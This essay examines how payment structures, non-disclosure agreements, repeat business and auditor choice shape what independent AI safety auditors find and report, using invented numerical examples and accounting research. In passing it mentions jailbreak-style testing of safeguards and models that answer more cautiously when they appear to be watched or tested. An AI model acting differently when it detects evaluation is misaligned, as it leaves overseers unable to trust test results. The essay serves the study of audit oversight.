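# How paying AI auditors affects what they find and report: fees, non-disclosure agreements and bounties

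## What AI auditors do and where money can influence them

An AI auditor is an outside person or organisation that examines an AI developer's models or safety practices. Most of this work is still voluntary. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that the leading companies largely control what auditors assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. Illinois, however, will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. California has created an official designation for audit organisations but does not require developers to hire one.

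Some auditors are nonprofits, such as METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Others are commercial firms. The consultancy Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models and test their safeguards under a partnership described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Governments also run institutes, and the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists nine countries, including Kenya and the United States, and the European Union as members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Other auditors are individual researchers, some working on contract and some uninvited. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

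The word "auditor" is somewhat contentious. According to an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR never intended to claim that it had audited anything. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues count one of METR's reviews among the first real audits of a leading developer, though only at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

### What an auditor examines

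Brundage and colleagues divide AI auditors' work into verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Both produce findings, which can be favourable or unfavourable. The term "flaw" is narrower and means a defect that lets an AI system cause harm or evade its safeguards, or that lets people misuse it.

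An auditor may examine whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon or carrying out AI research with no human help. To test a model's safeguards, auditors act as attackers would. They write prompts that get round its safety training, weaken its refusals over a long conversation, or rephrase a request that it has learned to refuse. An auditor can also examine how the company protects its models from theft, controls the systems its own staff use, and decides that a release is safe. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most assessments still concentrated on models and comparatively few examined the company.

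Developers run many of these tests themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the usual routine at its member AI developers. An internal team measures whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards and tests whether they work well enough to proceed. Outsiders can take part at either stage. They may check the developer's work by rerunning its tests, especially when the model scored just under a threshold, or by asking whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. They may instead use their own methods. The Forum also counts it as third-party assessment when an outsider lends expertise, but that seems closer to consulting, because a biosecurity specialist who designs a test for the developer's own use is not checking anyone's claim.

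Internal teams know their systems better than outsiders do, but Brundage and colleagues describe how launch dates put pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. Outside testers at government institutes in Britain and the United States have identified important safety issues before release, which the developers then fixed.

### Why developers want outside auditors

A developer has an obvious interest in saying that its model is safe. Business customers and government buyers hesitate over such claims, and insurers sometimes exclude AI-related harm altogether. A clean report from an outsider can help with all three groups, and may later serve as evidence in court that the company took reasonable care. An outsider can also review safety evidence and report conclusions when publishing the evidence itself would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic's *An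 update on independent evaluators* (2026), which followed the company's signing of a White House accord on outside auditing, gives this as a main reason for letting evaluators in.

A pass from an auditor is informative only if the auditor could have failed the system. Suppose a customer believes before the audit that a system is safe with probability p. The auditor always passes a safe system, and passes an unsafe one with probability q. After a pass, the customer's probability that the system is safe should be p / (p + (1 − p)q). If p is 70% and the auditor passes everything, so that q is 1, the probability stays at 70% and the customer has learned nothing from the report. If the auditor passes only one unsafe system in ten, the probability rises to about 96%.

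A developer that is confident in its system should therefore want a strict auditor. A developer with doubts does best with an auditor that the public believes is strict but that will pass the system anyway. Customers usually cannot tell which kind of developer they are dealing with, so an auditor's record of unwelcome conclusions matters a lot. METR has such a record. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) found that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR published both the original and updated versions of the review.

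### One engagement, from choice to publication

A developer that hopes to release a new model in a few months begins by choosing an auditor. It wants one with enough standing to impress outsiders, and has some reason to prefer one that will not cause trouble. The auditor wants to be the sort of organisation that developers choose. Anthropic says that its evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Those are sensible tests, but Anthropic applies them itself. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), experts raised the same concern about Anthropic and OpenAI picking their own reviewers.

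The next step is the contract, which Brundage and colleagues found is typically bespoke and confidential, so regulators and the public rarely see the terms. Where the developer pays, the fee can be fixed, time-based or contingent. A fixed fee is agreed in advance and stays the same whatever the hours or the result. A time-based fee is charged for each hour or day of work. A contingent fee depends on the result, such as a pass or the number of flaws the auditor finds. The form of the fee determines how much money the auditor gains or loses from another week of testing or an unwelcome finding.

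The contract usually covers secrecy as well. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids the auditor from revealing specified information. Some contracts might also include an approval right, which lets the developer block publication of all or part of a report. With a bounty, the developer publishes rules and offers a reward to anyone eligible who reports a valid flaw, so it doesn't need to negotiate these terms with a chosen auditor.

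Here the developer wants to protect its secrets and its reputation, and a single clause can protect both. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. That concern has some basis, since an auditor's staff could take what they learn to a rival. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators who work inside one company from working inside another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but it would also leave the auditor with fewer developers to turn to if its relationship with one broke down.

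The developer then gives the auditor access, which varies widely. Most of the evaluators whom Brundage and colleagues surveyed could only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as a paying customer can. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic began to give a METR team such access in October 2026. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors the following month, though Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

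Auditors may need to talk to a company's staff as well as read its documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that a million documents are as useless as none and that auditors mainly need access to people. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it was given internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

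When auditors get access matters as much as how deep that access is. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months, and some of the worst risks could arise in that period. A late finding can also be expensive for the developer, because acting on it may mean delaying the launch. Developers can use access to influence auditors, much as they can use fees, because they decide when to grant it and how much to grant, and even an auditor that takes no fee will need access for its next audit.

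The auditor then runs tests. The incentive to do less work is clearest at this stage, because effort costs money and outsiders can barely see it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the results of adversarial testing depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that even expert teams may miss a new kind of attack. So when testers find nothing, the safeguards may be good or the testers may have stopped early.

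Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, although the effects were small on average. An auditor who wants to see ordinary behaviour may therefore have to spend time disguising the test, and whether that is worthwhile depends partly on who pays for the time.

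Auditors can soften a draft report without writing anything false. For example, they can change "The safeguard failed in a third of our attempts" to "we identified opportunities to strengthen the safeguard". They could do this without the developer asking. Adan and colleagues cite an argument that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could endanger future access, even where nobody censors them. Hope of further paid work could have the same effect, and so could friendship. Chiodo worries that embedded evaluators who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise them. None of this shows how often auditors soften their reports.

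The developer now reviews the draft. This review is legitimate because auditors make mistakes, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence on the conclusions. The developer may also ask for particular information to be redacted before publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. That distinction can be hard to apply. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies treat as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

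One partial check is to let the auditor see and comment on what the company has cut. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR assessed the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026).

The last stage of an audit is publication. A developer gains from publicity for a favourable finding and from silence about an unfavourable one, while an auditor that wants a reputation for candour gains from publishing both. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency as the default. But Brundage and colleagues found that the documents developers release alongside a model sometimes mention outside evaluators only vaguely or don't name them. Auditors may also have to keep quiet. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains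 that, for work on unreleased models, even the developer's identity is restricted to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. There are good security reasons for this, but if a report is never published, outsiders may not know it exists.

### Three ways an audit can fail

An audit can fail to make a model's serious flaw public in three ways. The auditor may not look hard enough to find the flaw (a shallow search). The auditor may find it but play it down or leave it out of the report (a softened report). Or the auditor may report it plainly, but an NDA, an approval right or a redaction keeps it from the public (a buried finding).

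The chance that the public learns of the flaw is the chance that the auditor finds it, times the chance that the auditor then reports it plainly, times the chance that the reported finding reaches the public. If each of these is 80%, which is an invented figure but not an especially pessimistic one, the product is 51%. If the customer's calculation above uses that figure and counts any audit with no published flaw as a pass, a clean result raises a 70% belief in the system's safety to about 83%, compared with 96% for the stricter auditor.

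Shallow searches, softened reports and buried findings look the same from outside, but they do different damage. When a finding is buried, the developer knows about the flaw and can fix it, but customers and governments go on trusting a system they might have questioned. After a shallow search, even the developer doesn't know about the flaws it missed. The three failures also take different evidence to detect. A back-check, in which a second, independent examiner repeats a sample of the auditor's work, can expose a shallow search. To expose a softened report, somebody has to compare the published text with the auditor's test records. Neither method will reveal a buried finding if the same contract binds the second examiner.

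Multiplying the chances also makes the arrangement look somewhat better than it is, because it treats each chance as fixed. An auditor who expects the developer to remove an awkward finding has less reason to write it up plainly, and perhaps less reason to spend another week looking for it.

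## Fixed, hourly and result-based fees

With a fixed fee, the auditor pays for every extra day of testing, while an hourly fee passes that cost to the developer. A result-based fee can make the extra day more or less attractive, depending on which result it rewards. The differences can be large even if the auditor never writes anything false, as an invented example shows.

### How long each fee keeps an auditor looking

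Suppose that an AI system has five serious flaws and that an auditor finds each of them at a rate of 1% per day of work. Each flaw can be found only once, so the auditor expects to find fewer new flaws each day. After t days, it expects to have found 5(1 − e^(−0.01t)) flaws. Each day costs the auditor $2,000, mostly in salaries, and each serious flaw it reports adds $60,000 to the value of its reputation. Before starting, the auditor decides how many days to work, aiming to make as much money as possible.

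After t days, one more day yields about 0.05e^(−0.01t) flaws, which are worth $3,000e^(−0.01t) to the auditor. Under a fixed fee, the auditor stops when that value falls to $2,000, the cost of another day. This happens after 100 × ln(1.5), or about 41 days, when the auditor expects to have found 1.7 of the five flaws. The stopping point doesn't depend on the size of the fee. A developer that pays $1 million instead of $100,000 may attract a better auditor, but the same auditor would still stop on day 41.

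The same method gives the auditor's best choice under other fees:

| Fee | Days worked | Serious flaws found, on average (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | 41 | 1.7 |
| Fixed fee plus $25,000 for a pass | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed fee with a minimum of 60 days | 60 | 2.3 |
| Fixed fee plus $1,000 for each day worked | 110 | 3.3 |
| Fixed fee plus $60,000 for each flaw reported | 110 | 3.3 |
| Day rate above $2,000, with a limit of 150 days | 150 | 3.9 |

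The fixed-fee result depends heavily on reputation. If a reported flaw were worth less than $40,000 to the auditor, even the first day of testing would cost more than it was worth, and the auditor would do only what the contract required. An NDA that keeps findings secret could reduce their value to the auditor below that threshold.

With a day rate above $2,000, the auditor profits from every day of work whether or not it finds anything, so it works until it reaches the contract's limit. The developer therefore decides how deep the search goes by setting that limit. At the rate of discovery on day 150, finding one more flaw takes about 90 days and costs roughly $224,000 at $2,500 a day. That may still be worth paying if the flaw would help somebody build a weapon. The bigger problem is that the developer is paying for days, which an auditor can fill by rerunning easy tests or sending junior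 staff.

A bonus for a pass does the most damage, even when the bonus is fairly small. Suppose the developer adds $25,000 if the auditor reports no serious flaws. An honest auditor is certain to get the bonus if it never tests the system, and has a probability of e^(−0.05t) of getting it after t days of testing. The first day of testing brings in about $3,000 of reputation on average, but it costs $2,000 and lowers the expected bonus by about $1,200. The auditor loses money on that day and can't recover the loss by searching longer, so its best plan is not to test at all. It would still report a flaw it happened to come across, because $60,000 of reputation is worth more than the bonus. Hiding a known flaw becomes profitable only when the bonus exceeds $60,000, so a much smaller bonus can stop an auditor from searching without giving it a reason to lie. Real auditors usually can't report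 a pass without doing any work, but the bonus still gives them a reason to test less.

A bonus of $60,000 per flaw doubles the auditor's reward for each flaw to $120,000. The auditor now stops after 100 × ln(3), or about 110 days, and expects to find 3.3 flaws. It also has more reason to report what it finds, since hiding a flaw now means giving up $120,000 instead of $60,000. On this simple account, a bonus per flaw discourages both shallow searches and softened reports.

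However, the developer can get the same 110 days by paying half of the auditor's daily cost, because halving that cost has the same effect on the stopping point as doubling the reward. This costs the developer $110,000, compared with an expected $200,000 in bonuses, though in either case it may be able to negotiate a lower fixed fee in return. The auditor gains nothing by dragging out the work, because an idle day still costs it $1,000 if its staff are at their desks. The developer needs a way to check that they were there, such as records of the tests they ran.

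### A mixed fee in practice

Certification firms already combine fixed and daily fees. BSI, a British firm, has published a price list for assessments under the European Union's AI Act, which requires outside certification of some high-risk systems. *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists an application fee of at least €6,535 for a new client, before discounts for small firms. BSI keeps this fee even if the application fails. It then charges €2,390 a day to assess the company's quality management and at least €4,356 a day, for a minimum of three days, to assess the system's documentation, datasets and models. BSI was still seeking the official designation it needed to do this work.

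BSI sets the number of days during the application, based on factors such as the complexity of the system's purpose. An assessor who becomes suspicious halfway through might therefore run out of paid time. Under the price list, BSI's own requests for further evidence can lengthen an assessment, which partly solves this problem. In the invented example, an auditor would find almost nothing in three days, although checking documents against legal requirements is a narrower job than looking for unknown flaws.

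None of those charges depends on a pass, but BSI also charges an annual management fee of €2,720 to €9,630, which begins only after it issues a certificate. The fee covers work such as hours of client support, so BSI gains from a pass only through the profit in the fee, which may be trivial. Still, a developer or regulator who wants to know whether an auditor gains from a favourable result has to look at the whole price list, not just the charge for the assessment.

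### What a bonus per flaw spoils

In practice the auditor has to decide where one flaw ends and the next begins, which the invented example leaves out. Suppose that on day 41 it finds a prompt that gets round a model's refusals in English, and the same trick works in French and Hindi. Reporting this as one flaw earns it a $60,000 bonus, while reporting it as three earns $180,000. Finding two new flaws instead would take about 90 more days on average. The bonus also gives the auditor a reason to call a borderline flaw serious, which it can do without lying because severity is a matter of judgement.

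Having a second person grade the reports can limit this kind of inflation, but it is harder to correct for what the auditor never investigates. Even with the bonus, a day's work is worth $2,000 to the auditor only if it has at least a one-in-60 chance of finding a flaw. Some questions take much longer. Finding out whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test might take 300 days, and the auditor would not attempt it unless the total reward for that flaw came to about $600,000. The developer could pay more for worse flaws, which would help with slow and dangerous questions but would also increase the reward for exaggerating.

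The auditor earns no bonus for showing that a system is safe, so it tests the safest systems least. It would stop after 18 days, despite the bonus, if it expected two flaws instead of five, and would never start if it expected only one. A developer with a nearly flawless system could offer a generous bonus per flaw, receive a report that lists no flaws, and still have very little evidence of safety to show its customers.

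### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists have studied this problem in other kinds of work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents preferred a fixed wage to a bonus based only on what tests could measure, because they feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

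The article proves that the opponents can be right. In its simplest version, a homeowner hires a building contractor, who divides attention between two tasks. The homeowner can measure one of them, such as finishing on time, but can't measure the other, such as attention to detail. The contractor receives αx + β, where x is measured performance, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed sum. The proof makes three assumptions:

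- an hour costs the contractor the same whichever task it goes to
- the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus
- the job is worthless if the unmeasured task gets no attention.

Under these assumptions the best bonus rate is zero. With any positive α, the contractor spends every hour on the measured task, because only that task earns extra money, and the job becomes worthless. If α is zero, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes. This result holds even for a contractor who doesn't care about risk, so it doesn't depend on the common objection that bonuses make income uncertain.

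An AI audit partly fits this account, because a developer can count reported flaws fairly easily but can't easily measure how carefully the auditor considered whether the whole safety case is sound. The third assumption looks too strong, though. A list of real flaws is useful to the developer even if the auditor ignored every larger question, and an auditor who spends weeks attacking a model may learn things that make the larger questions easier to answer.

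Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula that allows for this. When one task can't be measured at all, and the worker does some of both, the best bonus rate on the measured task is a fraction with this on top:

B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂ is how much harder one task gets as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for the auditor's time, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller, perhaps zero. If looking for flaws makes the wider judgement easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger. The right bonus probably differs between attacking a safeguard, where most of what the auditor learns comes from the attacks, and reviewing a company's risk report.

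The case for fixed pay also assumes that an auditor will do good work on the unmeasured task when its pay doesn't steer it away. The auditor in the invented example doesn't meet that condition even under a fixed fee, because it gains reputation only from the flaws it reports, which has the same effect as a bonus per flaw. So if customers and journalists admire auditors only for discoveries, a fixed fee alone will not make auditors take slow questions seriously.

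One remedy is to divide the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and give the other the rest. A developer could likewise pay one team for each flaw it finds and a different auditor a fixed fee to judge the system as a whole. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality closely, and a developer that paid by the flaw would need to do the same.

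Some evidence suggests that firms behave as this theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which sold through their own employees in some districts and through independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers found it to measure each person's sales. Electronics sales are very different from AI auditing, but the finding suggests that difficulty of measurement affects real contracts.

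### Should an auditor's pay depend on its report?

Research on financial auditors doesn't support a blanket rule against tying pay to the report. Melumad and Thoman (1990), in *An equilibrium analysis of optimal audit contracts*, modelled firms that hire auditors to certify their accounts in the hope of borrowing more cheaply. Except in rare cases, the best contract tied pay to the report, sometimes paying more for a favourable report and sometimes more for an unfavourable one.

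A firm with sound accounts can promise its auditor a large sum for an unfavourable report because it is unlikely to have to pay. A firm with something to hide would find the same promise expensive, so making it can signal confidence in the accounts. A developer that offers a large bonus for each serious flaw may be showing confidence in a similar way. But Melumad and Thoman also found a reason to ban such contracts. In some circumstances, lenders can learn nothing from audits if firms are free to make the fee depend on the report, and a ban makes informative audits possible.

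*Monitoring and Collusion* (Acemoglu, 1994) considers a manager who always wants a project to continue and so always reports that it is going well. Shareholders hire an auditor who may discover that the manager's report is too optimistic, but the manager can offer a bribe to keep the auditor quiet. If they all deal with each other only once, and the bribe is enforceable, shareholders do best to make the fee depend on what the auditor reports, so that concealing bad news costs the auditor money. When the auditor hopes for reappointment, however, a flat fee combined with the threat of a lawsuit works better, because a bonus adds to the income that the auditor is afraid of losing. This remedy requires courts that can recognise a bad audit, which would probably be difficult in AI auditing, where methods are new and testers disagree about what a competent search includes.

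In *The Theory of Auditing Economics*, a review of the theoretical literature, Ye (2023) notes that contingent fees do not necessarily lead to untruthful reports. These findings come from mathematical models, so they show what can happen under stated assumptions, not how often it happens. They still show that it matters which audit outcome earns a bonus, since a bonus for a pass and a bonus for bad news give the auditor reasons to distort a report in opposite directions.

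### Why regulators ban contingent fees

The rules for auditors mostly don't make that distinction. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit listed companies. Under Rule 3521, in the PCAOB's *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards*, an accounting firm "is not independent of its audit client" if it provides the client with "any service or product" for "a contingent fee or a commission", or receives such a payment from the client directly or indirectly. The ban lasts throughout the audit period and covers everything the firm sells to that client, including tax advice.

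The PCAOB's rule defines a contingent fee broadly, as any deal under which the client pays nothing "unless a specified finding or result is attained", or in which the amount is "otherwise dependent upon the finding or result" of the work. The definition excludes fees that a court or other public authority fixes and that do not depend on a finding or result. The PCAOB adopted the rule in July 2005, according to a notice by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2006).

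A 2004 letter from the SEC's *Office of the Chief Accountant* explains the reasoning using tax credits as an example. If an accounting firm's pay grows with the credits it obtains for a client, the firm gains from maximizing them. The firm must then judge, as the client's auditor, whether the accounts state the effect of those credits correctly. Accounting Today's *SEC Slams 'Contingent Fee' Loophole* (2004) describes a second concern, that such fees create "a mutuality of interest" between the firm and its client.

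The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Article 37, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, excludes auditors who work for "fees which are contingent on the result of the audit". Nineteen companies published the first reports at the end of 2024. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found unjustified gaps in them, and auditors who seemed reluctant to interpret the law or assess systemic risks meaningfully. Inexperience with a new law may explain some of these problems. But the invented example also gives reason to expect them, since banning a reward for a pass gives the auditor no new reason to keep looking.

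The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), a template for product-safety laws, says that the pay of senior managers and assessors at a body that certifies products "shall not depend on the number of assessments carried out" or on what the assessors conclude. The ban on paying per assessment addresses haste as well as bias, because an assessor paid for each completed file would have a reason to finish quickly even if a pass and a fail paid the same.

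Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the Act builds on this template. However, *Article 31* of the Act, which sets out the requirements for certifying bodies, has no rule on how they pay their staff. It requires them only to be independent of the companies they assess and to have procedures that safeguard impartiality. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended several neighbouring articles without adding a pay rule. The omission may matter less where AI is part of a product such as a lift or a machine, because certification then follows the law for that product, and most of those laws also build on the template.

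Neither Rule 3521 nor Article 37 was written for voluntary tests of AI models. An auditor can still adopt a similar ban for itself, as Apollo Research did in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

### Do the same reasons count against payment per flaw?

Read literally, the PCAOB's definition covers payment per flaw, because the amount depends on what the auditor finds. Article 37 probably covers it too. But one reason for the American ban, that the auditor and client would have a mutual interest in the result, clearly doesn't apply here. A developer wants a clean report, while an auditor with a bonus for each flaw wants to report many flaws.

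The reasoning about tax credits still applies. The auditor gains from a higher count and also decides what the count should be. The client's wish for a low count doesn't make the auditor impartial, and the two biases won't reliably cancel out.

They do affect readers of the report differently. The customer from earlier gives a system a 70% chance of being safe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an auditor paid a bonus per flaw reports a serious flaw in 90% of unsafe systems, but also in 30% of safe ones because it stretches the definition of "serious". After an adverse report, the customer should still give the system a 44% chance of being safe, so the warning is much weaker than it looks. After a clean report, the chance rises to 94%, because the auditor had a strong reason to find something and didn't. A clean report is this reassuring only if the auditor really searched. A bonus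 alone won't ensure that when flaws seem rare, so the contract would also need to require a minimum number of days.

A bonus for a pass does the opposite, and makes the clean reports that developers show to customers, insurers and governments less reliable. That seems a much better reason for a ban. A sensible safeguard for payment per flaw is to have someone other than the auditor decide which flaws count and how serious they are. The developer is a poor choice because, in the invented example, it pays $60,000 for each flaw it accepts, and the flaws also embarrass it. Bounties also pay per flaw, so they need a credible grader for the same reason.

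## Repeat business when the audited company chooses and pays

An auditor on a fixed fee earns the same for a pass as for a fail, but the fee covers only one audit. The developer decides who gets the next contract after reading the report. If harsh reports make renewal less likely, the auditor's income over several years depends on its findings, even though no single fee does. Rules against contingent fees don't prevent this, because it needs no written or spoken agreement.

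### Cheap first contracts and profitable later ones

In 1981 the accounting economist Linda DeAngelo explained why an auditor might care so much about keeping a client (recounted in Simunic and Stein, 1986, *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*). The first audit of a client costs the auditor more than later ones because it has to learn how the client's business works. Bidders know that the winner will have lower costs from the second year on, so competition pushes the first fee below the cost of the first audit, a practice called low-balling. The winner makes the money back from later fees that exceed its costs.

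Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI audit costs the auditor $200,000 in the first year, while it learns the developer's systems, and $150,000 in each later year. The auditor expects to do four later audits at $170,000 each, for a total profit of $80,000. It can therefore bid $120,000 for the first audit, losing $80,000, and still break even over five years, ignoring interest. This gives the developer some power over the auditor, which won't recover its loss if the developer switches to another auditor after the first year.

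The discount doesn't create this power. Once the first audit is over, the auditor has lost that money whatever it writes. An auditor that had charged full price for the first audit would be just as keen to keep a client that was about to bring in $80,000.

Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year. Later research on American accounting firms also only partly supports DeAngelo. A study reported in CPA Practice Advisor found no sign of low-balling among the four largest firms, but their fees rose as client relationships lengthened. One of the researchers, Professor Ghosh, warned that this could threaten the firms' independence. So later contracts can be profitable even if the first one wasn't cheap, and DeAngelo's argument depends only on the later profits.

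AI auditors probably face high learning costs. A new auditor may have to pass the developer's security checks, connect its tests to unfamiliar internal tools and work out which employees know what. An auditor may also value the next audit even if it makes no profit on it. Brundage and colleagues write that AI assessors choose projects partly for what they can learn, for example by trying a new kind of access.

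### When silence pays

The auditor in the earlier example gains $60,000 in reputation from each serious flaw it reports. Suppose each reported flaw also carries a 30% chance that the developer drops the auditor, which would then lose $500,000 in profit from future work. Reporting a flaw then costs the auditor $150,000 on average and gains it $60,000, so an auditor that cares only about money would not report the flaw.

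In general, such an auditor reports a flaw only if

R > L × V

where R is the gain in reputation, L is the chance that the report loses the client, and V is the profit from future work. With the figures above, silence pays as soon as L is greater than 12%.

A much smaller risk is enough to stop the auditor from searching for flaws. Once L passes 4%, a reported flaw is worth less to the auditor than $40,000, the minimum that justifies a first day of testing. If L is between 4% and 12%, the auditor would report any flaw it came across but has no financial reason to search for one. Under a fixed fee, even a 2% risk cuts the search from 41 days to 22 and the expected number of flaws found from 1.7 to 1.

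But the auditor can lose the client only once, so each extra flaw it reports adds less to its expected loss. If it has found eight serious flaws, and each carries a separate 30% chance of dismissal, reporting all of them costs it about $471,000 on average and gains it $480,000, so it does slightly better to report everything. The threat of dismissal therefore protects a developer whose system has two or three serious flaws better than one whose system has many.

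Rechecking some audits can deter auditors from hiding flaws. Suppose a second examiner rechecks one report in five, finds every hidden flaw in those reports, and can penalise the auditor. The auditor gains $90,000 by hiding a flaw instead of reporting it, so with a one-in-five chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $450,000 to deter it. If the second examiner would find only half of the hidden flaws, the penalty must exceed $900,000. A penalty that large could bankrupt a small auditor, and raising it beyond what the auditor can pay adds no further deterrence.

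Assigning auditors removes the loss that a penalty would otherwise have to outweigh. If the developer has no say in who audits it next, L is zero and the auditor gains $60,000 by reporting, even without a penalty.

| Arrangement | What the auditor gains by reporting one flaw instead of hiding it |
|---|---|
| Developer chooses the next auditor | −$90,000 |
| The same, with a 20% back-check and a $250,000 penalty | −$40,000 |
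| The same, with a 20% back-check and a $450,000 penalty | $0 |
| Someone else assigns the next auditor | $60,000 |
| The same, with a 20% back-check and a $250,000 penalty | $110,000 |

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

A developer can get a favorable audit without threatening anyone if it can find an auditor that already shares its view of what is safe. Suppose there are ten honest auditors who disagree about what counts as safe. All ten would pass a safe system, and three would also pass a certain unsafe one. If the developer had to accept an auditor drawn at random, a pass would raise the customer's belief that the system is safe from 70% to about 89%. If the developer knows which three are lenient and hires one of them, a pass should leave the customer's belief at 70%. Examining the chosen auditor's conduct would reveal nothing wrong, because the auditor reported its honest judgment.

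Companies seem to choose their auditors partly by how favourable they expect the reports to be. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite research showing that a company is more likely to change its auditor after a critical report. They suggest that an auditor may also make a cheap first bid to signal that it will be accommodating. But they concede that there is only indirect evidence that hiring and firing decisions make audits worse. A company that has just had a critical report is often in trouble and may have other reasons to look for a new auditor.

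AI developers have had few auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the start of 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. They put METR's staff at between 21 and 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. The small number of auditors makes it harder to shop for a lenient one, but the field is growing and commercial firms have begun to enter it. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing may turn into "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine. A developer can also predict an AI auditor's attitude fairly well before hiring it, since most auditors publish research on the risks they worry about.

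### Bias without any intention to deceive

The auditor in the invented example knows about the flaw and decides to hide it. Moore and colleagues think such deliberate corruption is the exception, and that most biased audits come from auditors who believe they are being fair. They draw on psychological research showing that people who want to reach a conclusion notice the evidence for it and look for flaws in the evidence against it.

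An AI auditor has many opportunities to favour the client through decisions that are individually defensible. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in three of 100 attempts. An auditor who would rather not upset the developer may look closely at those three and find that one prompt was oddly worded and another answer was too vague to be useful. The same auditor probably won't check the 97 refusals as carefully to see whether any of them leaked dangerous information.

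Moore and colleagues discuss two other findings that bear on AI audits. People are more willing to approve somebody else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. This matters when an auditor reviews a risk report that the developer has already written, as METR has done for Anthropic, instead of reaching its own conclusion. People also tend to stick to a course once they have committed to it. Moore and colleagues imagine an accountant who lets a borderline practice through one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and the accountant can't object without casting doubt on the earlier decision. By the fourth year the accountant and the client are covering up together. Moore and colleagues suggest that something like this may partly explain how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of the energy company Enron.

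A penalty for hiding flaws does little to deter auditors who don't think they are hiding any. In experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), people's judgements shifted towards the interests of a party they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests they believed what they said.

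### Experts who were told which side had hired them

Professional training doesn't seem to remove this bias. The clearest evidence comes from *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, a 2013 paper by Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues on an experiment with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the method. The researchers offered free training in two standard tests of how dangerous an offender is, on condition that participants came back some weeks later to score case files for $100 each. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 returned. A retired lawyer talked to them for 15 minutes, telling half that they were working for the prosecution and the other half that they were working for the defence.

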